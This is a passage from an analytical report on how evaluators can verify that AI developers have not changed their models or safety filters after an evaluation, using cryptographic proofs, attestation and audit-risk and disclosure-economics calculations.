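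*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that the evaluators still had to take some things on trust. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, which is a serious weakness if the evaluator wants to stop relying on Google's word. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%, but they took this figure from NVIDIA rather than measuring it themselves.

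Google wanted to show that its model could not have seen the questions in advance, which is a narrower aim than checking for changes. The paper describes no later check that customers were getting the same weights.

### Proofs of what a model computed

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust Google's signature or NVIDIA's chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining proofs of a model's answers to a whole dataset so that outsiders could verify a developer's claimed test score.

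The main obstacle was speed. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper's own method commits to a calculation in milliseconds and then opens one path through the network for checking, which reveals the weights on that path. Without graphics chips, proofs are slow even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for the smallest version of GPT-2 took about 104 seconds for 16 tokens.

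Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a request of this length costs 6.4 cents to prove. At that speed, proving 1,000 test answers would take about 26 hours.

A developer wouldn't have to prove every answer it gave to customers either. It could log a hash of each reply as it sent it, and an evaluator could later choose 1,000 at random for the developer to prove. At Sable's price, those proofs would cost $64. If one logged reply in 100 had come from another model, the evaluator would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of picking none of them. Proving replies from a frontier model would cost more, and the evaluator couldn't check replies the developer left out of the log.

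Sable would suit open models better because it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Sable also works only with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers in its calculations, since ordinary AI calculations can vary slightly between machines. This version's most probable next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and evaluators would have to test that same version.

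Anthropic has built a system called FlashProve that does hide the weights. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with it, FlashProve can prove inference by Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. One H100 can handle a stretch of 1,024 tokens about every 9 seconds, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows the stretch. FlashProve doesn't check how the model picks tokens at random, and it would accept a reply that the developer had cut short.

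*FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the approach to hidden system prompts, stopping rules and tool calls. Such proofs could cover some of the configuration around a model, where many changes happen. But the demonstrations include Qwen3 models with only 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

### Proofs of how a model was trained

A proof of training would show that a developer had followed the procedure it declared. *VeriLoRA* (2025) produces such proofs for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, making a proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and checking it took less than 4. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 130.6 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens. It also has to commit to the weights, which adds roughly half an hour for the largest model.

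At that rate, proving training on a trillion tokens one sample at a time would take about 8,000 years. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but evaluators would more likely check a random selection of steps. Random checks work well when the procedure was wrong throughout the run. But if only one step in 1,000 was wrong, an evaluator who checked 300 would miss the problem about 74% of the time (0.999^300).

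### How soon could frontier companies use them?

Published estimates of how ready these methods are remain vague. The organisers of the May workshop thought that proving which version of a model is running was technically feasible with current methods. They thought that real-time proofs of inference for frontier models were increasingly plausible "in coming years", but that many approaches were not yet ready for use at scale. They considered enclaves generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and thought they gave limited protection against an attacker with physical access to the chips. A developer has physical access to its own machines. In January, Brundage and colleagues had recommended that leading companies pilot audits at AAL-3 first and at AAL-4 later.

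Since then, Google has tested attestation with secret material on both sides, and Anthropic, which had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference, now has FlashProve. But Google's test used a small model on a single chip, and the published FlashProve results are for another developer's open model. Neither result covers a company's strongest model in normal service. Proving which weights answered a request will probably become practical well before proving that no other copy is running, because the second requires evidence about every machine the developer could use.

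Developers could adopt hashes and logs much sooner, since neither needs new hardware. If Larch's developer had hashed every version of the weights and filter, and sent an evaluator the log's latest hash each week, the evaluator would have had a dated list of changes to ask about when it returned in July. The list would include the engineers' unfiltered server only if someone had recorded it.

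## How much should a report of no material change reassure?

With a dated list of hashes, an evaluator could see which of Larch's files had changed. Most evaluators have no such list and must decide how far to believe a report of no material change. They can estimate the probability that the report is correct from rough figures for how often safety-relevant changes happen and how often developers notice and report them. Nobody has measured these rates for a frontier developer, so the figures below are illustrative.

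### From 30% to 16%

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a material safety change during an evaluation interval. The developer has a 70% chance of noticing a change and an 80% chance of reporting one that it notices. The 20% of noticed changes that go unreported include those that staff wrongly judge immaterial and those they hide. Suppose also that the developer never reports a change that did not happen.

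In 1,000 such intervals:

- A material change happens in 300 and none happens in 700.
- The developer notices 210 of the 300 changes and misses 90.
- It reports 168 of the 210 and leaves out 42.
- It issues 832 clean reports, of which 700 are true and 132 (90 + 42) are false.

Reports therefore catch 56% of changes (0.7 × 0.8), and the chance that a clean report is false is 132/832, or 15.9%. The report has roughly halved the evaluator's initial doubt, but someone who took such reports at face value would still be wrong about one time in six. In general, if p is the chance of a change and m is the share of changes that reports miss, the chance of a change after a clean report is

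pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose the evaluator runs an independent check that catches 60% of the changes missing from the reports. The check would find about 79 of the 132, leaving 53 among 753 clean results, or 7.0%. If the evaluator can look only at material the developer selects, the check might catch 10% of them. That would leave about 119 changes among 819 clean results, or 14.5%, which is only slightly better than with no check.

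The table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Clean report alone | With independent check (60%) | With developer-selected check (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 15.9% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Chance of a change is 10% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Chance of a change is 60% | 39.8% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| Developer notices 40% of changes | 22.6% | 10.4% | 20.8% |
| Developer notices every change | 7.9% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
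| Developer reports half of what it notices | 21.8% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Developer reports all it notices | 11.4% | 4.9% | 10.4% |

With the original figures, a report of no material change from a developer that discloses every change it notices would still leave an 11.4% chance of an unnoticed change. In known cases, developers have taken from hours to months to notice problems, so the assumed 70% chance of noticing a change may be too high for subtle ones. In Rice and Weber's accounting study, companies disclosed only 32.4% of weak controls. If developers reported the same share of changes, a report of no material change would leave a 22.5% chance that one had occurred.

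Averages can also hide large differences between developers. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 10% chance of a change and reports that catch 80% of changes. The other half are careless, with a 50% chance of a change and reports that catch 32%. The averages are still 30% and 56%, but after a clean report, the chance of a change is 2% at a careful developer and 40% at a careless one. Both could use the same wording. An evaluator who can't tell which kind of developer wrote the report should put the chance at 20.5%, not the 15.9% calculated from the averages.

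### The auditors' risk formula

Auditors have long used a similar calculation. The PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the US standard on audit risk, divides the risk of approving false accounts into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone the accounts are to a material error before considering any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect the error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures will miss it.

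For Larch, inherent risk corresponds to the 30% chance of a change, control risk to the 44% chance that the change goes unreported, and detection risk to the 40% chance that an independent check misses it. Their product is 5.3%, lower than the 7.0% calculated above.

The figures differ because they measure different probabilities. Before anyone reports or checks anything, there is a 5.3% chance that a change will happen and go unnoticed at every stage. Once the report and the check both indicate no change, the evaluator can rule out the cases in which either would have found one, and the chance that a change has happened anyway is 7.0%. *Audit risk in terms of probabilities* (Johnstone, 1994) argued that this conditional probability is the more suitable measure. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) reported that auditors in the United States and Britain traditionally multiplied the risks,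 while a Canadian approach used the conditional version.

The choice of formula matters most when errors are common. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, calculated the risk both ways for an audit in which three successive safeguards missed 30%, 40% and 25% of errors. With an inherent risk of 25%, multiplication gave 0.75% and the conditional formula gave 0.99%. With 75%, they gave 2.25% and 8.26%. If an error was certain, multiplication gave 3%, although the true risk was 100%.

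AI developers change their systems so often that the chance of a material change may well be near the top of this range. If it were 90%, a clean report would still leave it at about 80%, and the evaluator would do better to retest the model than to ask more questions. Multiplication also leads evaluators to plan checks that are too weak. To bring Larch's remaining risk down to 5%, the independent check would have to catch 62% of the changes missing from the reports according to multiplication, but 72% according to the conditional formula.

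Johnstone also pointed out that interpreting a test result requires knowing how often the test raises false alarms. If Larch's developer wrongly reported a change in 10% of the unchanged intervals, there would be only 630 correct clean reports, and the chance of a change after a clean report would rise from 15.9% to 17.3%. If it reported changes in 56% of unchanged intervals, the same rate as in changed ones, the chance would stay at 30% after a clean report, so the evaluator would learn nothing from it.

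### Why shared blind spots matter more than the number of checks

The calculation for the independent check used the share of the developer's missed changes that the check catches. An evaluator could easily use the share of all changes by mistake. Suppose trials show that a check catches 60% of all changes, or 180 of the 300. If these are mostly conspicuous changes, 150 of them might be among the 168 that the developer already reports. The check would then catch only 30 of the 132 that the developer misses, and the remaining risk would be 12.7% instead of 7.0%.

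Adding checks helps little if they all have the same weakness. Suppose half of the 132 missed changes left no trace in the company's records, and each check independently catches 60% of the changes it could detect. The table compares checks that depend on those records with checks that don't.

| Number of checks | No shared blind spot | Half of missed changes invisible to all checks |
|---|---|---|
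| 1 | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 8.6% |

An unlimited number of checks on a developer's records would leave more risk than a single check that could find any kind of change. For example, a developer might truthfully list an internal review, an outside audit and a signed letter from the chief executive as three safeguards. If all three rely on the same log of filter edits, none will reveal an edit that nobody logged.

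Auditors face the same problem when they look for missing transactions. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor might start with shipping documents, which exist whether or not anyone recorded the sale. An evaluator of Larch could start with the servers that handled customers' requests, check which filter each one was running, and compare the results with the log. Every server would need a chance of being selected, including the one that the company's engineers use without a filter.

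Under the same standard, an auditor who can't examine some items in a sample should consider whether the conclusion would change if all of those items were wrong. If it would, the auditor should look for other evidence. An evaluator could treat redacted records the same way. If 3 of 50 filter edits are redacted and a single bad edit could invalidate the January finding, the 47 acceptable edits are not enough to support a clean conclusion.

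### When does silence reveal bad news?

So far we have assumed that the developer reports 80% of what it notices, whatever outsiders do. In practice, it will probably report more if silence makes outsiders suspicious. Economists have studied when this happens.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who can withhold information but can't lie, because buyers can check any statement later at no cost. In his example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. If the seller labels the box "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the full number.

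*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for cases where an interested party chooses which data to show a decision-maker, as when a company reports to its regulator. The regulator does best to adopt "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, and the company then does best to disclose everything. But this works only if the regulator can detect that something is missing. It can if a form asks for the filter's current miss rate and the company leaves it out, but not if the company makes only a general statement that there has been no material change.

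The argument also fails if the company might not know the answer. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the company's future earnings. One reason is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a mathematical version of this idea that can be applied to Larch's filter.

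Suppose the filter's miss rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and there is a 70% chance that the developer has measured it. The developer can publish the true figure or stay silent, and it wants the evaluator's estimate to be as low as possible. In the model, it publishes any figure below about 6.5% and withholds anything higher. Some silent developers have not measured the filter, and their miss rates average 5%. The others have measured it, and their miss rates average 8.2%. Weighting the two groups by how common they are, an evaluator who sees no figure should estimate 6.5%. If a developer knows its filter misses 10% of harmful requests, staying silent therefore leaves the evaluator's estimate 3.5 percentage points too low.

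If the chance that the developer has measured the filter rises to 90%, it will withhold only figures above 7.6%. If everyone knows it has measured the filter, Grossman's result applies again and it discloses everything. Monitoring therefore helps the developer notice changes and, if outsiders can verify it, also prevents the developer from withholding a bad figure by appearing not to have one. An evaluator should ask for proof of when the developer last measured the filter before asking whether the filter has got worse.

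In this model, the developer withholds the worst results. If the same is true of Larch, the 42 changes that the developer noticed but left out are likely to be more serious than the 168 it reported. A company can also hide bad results among inconclusive ones, as *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows for a seller whose product tests sometimes fail to give an answer. Similarly, a developer might stay silent about a fairly good result if publishing its miss rate would reveal a trade secret, which makes silence a weaker sign of a bad result.

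Outsiders can sometimes work out afterwards that a company was withholding information. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggests that if investors learn bad news from another source and managers then release information showing it is less bad than investors feared, the managers probably already had that information. Google's reassurances about the Gemini breaches, which it gave only after a newspaper asked, fit this pattern.

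### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom assume that companies can't get away with lying, but a clean report often contains claims that an outsider can't verify, such as that staff know of no better method for drawing out Larch's abilities. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed messages that the receiver can't check and that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. They found that the sender reveals only a range containing the truth, and that this range can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

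Suppose an evaluator can't check the filter's miss rate, and the developer wants the evaluator's estimate to be one percentage point below the true figure. Under the standard assumption that the developer's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred estimate, it can credibly send only two messages, "below 7%" and "above 7%". The evaluator will estimate 3.5% after the first and 8.5% after the second. A developer at exactly 7% wants an estimate of 6%, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the developer wanted the estimate to be 2.5 points or more below the truth, no message would be credible, and the evaluator would learn nothing even from a precise claim that the filter misses 2.3%.

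A signed statement backed by penalties is stronger evidence than one without them, but weaker than a verified fact. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender whose penalty grows the further a statement is from the truth. The sender nearly always exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts the claim. Larger penalties reduce the exaggeration, but however large they are, some senders whose true situations differ, all near the favourable end of the range, still make the same claim. A clean report is the most favourable claim a developer can make about an interval, so this overlap should occur there. A developer with no change and one with a small but material change may both sign it, even if penalties deter a developer that has removed its filter altogether.

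Outside checks can also affect how much the developer reports. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that, under some conditions, companies respond to better outside information by revealing more if concealment is penalized, but less if disclosure is burdensome. In the second case, whoever receives the report can end up worse off. Suppose Larch's developer reports only 70% of what it notices, instead of 80%, because it expects the evaluator to find the rest. With the developer-selected check, the remaining risk would be 16.4%, slightly higher than the 15.9% with no check. Penalizing concealment and making disclosure easier should therefore come before adding weak checks.

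### How a clean report ages

Even a true clean report describes only the period up to its cut-off date. If the 30% chance of a change applies to a six-month interval and the monthly rate is constant, the chance of a change in any one month is about 5.8% (1 − 0.7^(1/6)). If r is the risk left by a clean report and h is the monthly rate, the chance that something has changed after t more months is

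1 − (1 − r)(1 − h)^t.

For Larch, this gives 15.9% on the cut-off date, 20.7% a month later, 29.6% after three months and 41.1% after six. After about three months, the evaluator's doubt is back to the 30% it was before the report. If a company publishes its report 30 days after the cut-off, as Anthropic's policy allows, a third of that time has already passed.

If an evaluator independently checks the report, the risk starts at 7.0% and takes about seven weeks to reach 15.9%. A checked report is therefore about as reassuring seven weeks after its cut-off date as an unchecked report is on its cut-off date.

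The real rate is unlikely to be constant, because developers often make several changes around a launch and few while they prepare the next model. Findings about governance probably go out of date more slowly than findings about a model's behaviour, so an evaluator could use a separate monthly rate for each kind and decide when to return based on the highest.

An evaluation becomes less reliable with age even if every later report is clean. If each report covers only its own six months, four clean reports in a row leave about a 50% chance of at least one unreported change (1 − 0.841^4). Monthly reports would disclose changes sooner, but six clean ones leave a 14.7% chance, hardly less than the 15.9% left by one clean report covering the same six months. In practice the monthly figure could be higher, because a developer may not have had time to notice a change made the week before. A long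 series of clean reports might mean that the developer rarely changes anything or that it rarely notices when it does. The evaluator can't tell which from the reports alone, so it eventually has to test the model again.

### Which inputs could be measured?

An evaluator could estimate the chance of a material change by repeating the full evaluation at the end of a random sample of intervals and counting how often the old finding no longer holds.

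The evaluator could measure how often the developer notices changes by planting some. With permission from a few senior people, it would make these changes at random times without telling the staff who watch for them. To avoid putting anyone at risk, it could weaken the filter on an isolated copy of Larch that has the usual monitoring, or make the filter stricter for a small share of real customers. For each change, it would record whether anyone noticed, how long this took, whether staff considered it material and whether it appeared in the draft report. The evaluator would reveal all the planted changes before the developer signed the final report, so that nobody signed a false statement.

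Suppose the evaluator plants 40 changes and staff report 22. The estimated catch rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 69%. If the chance of a change before the report is still 30%, a clean report would leave a 12% to 21% chance that a change had occurred. If staff instead reported all of 20 planted changes, the evaluator could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 14% of changes like these, which would leave a chance of at most 5.6%. That would be strong evidence, but only for the kinds of change the evaluator thought to plant. If it planted only new filters and prompts, it would learn nothing about whether staff notice a habit a model picks up in training.

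Planted changes are a much weaker test of candour. An engineer who finds one can report it without embarrassing a colleague or delaying a launch, while reporting a real change may do both. To estimate how often a developer reports real changes, an evaluator with internal access could compile its own list and compare it with the developer's. Suppose the developer reports 12 changes in a year and the evaluator independently finds 10, of which the developer reported 6, or 60%. If this rate also holds for the changes the evaluator didn't find, there were about 20 in total (12/0.6). The two lists together cover 16, so about four are still unknown. If both lists came from the same change log, the estimate of 20 would probably be too low, because neither list would include a change that nobody logged.
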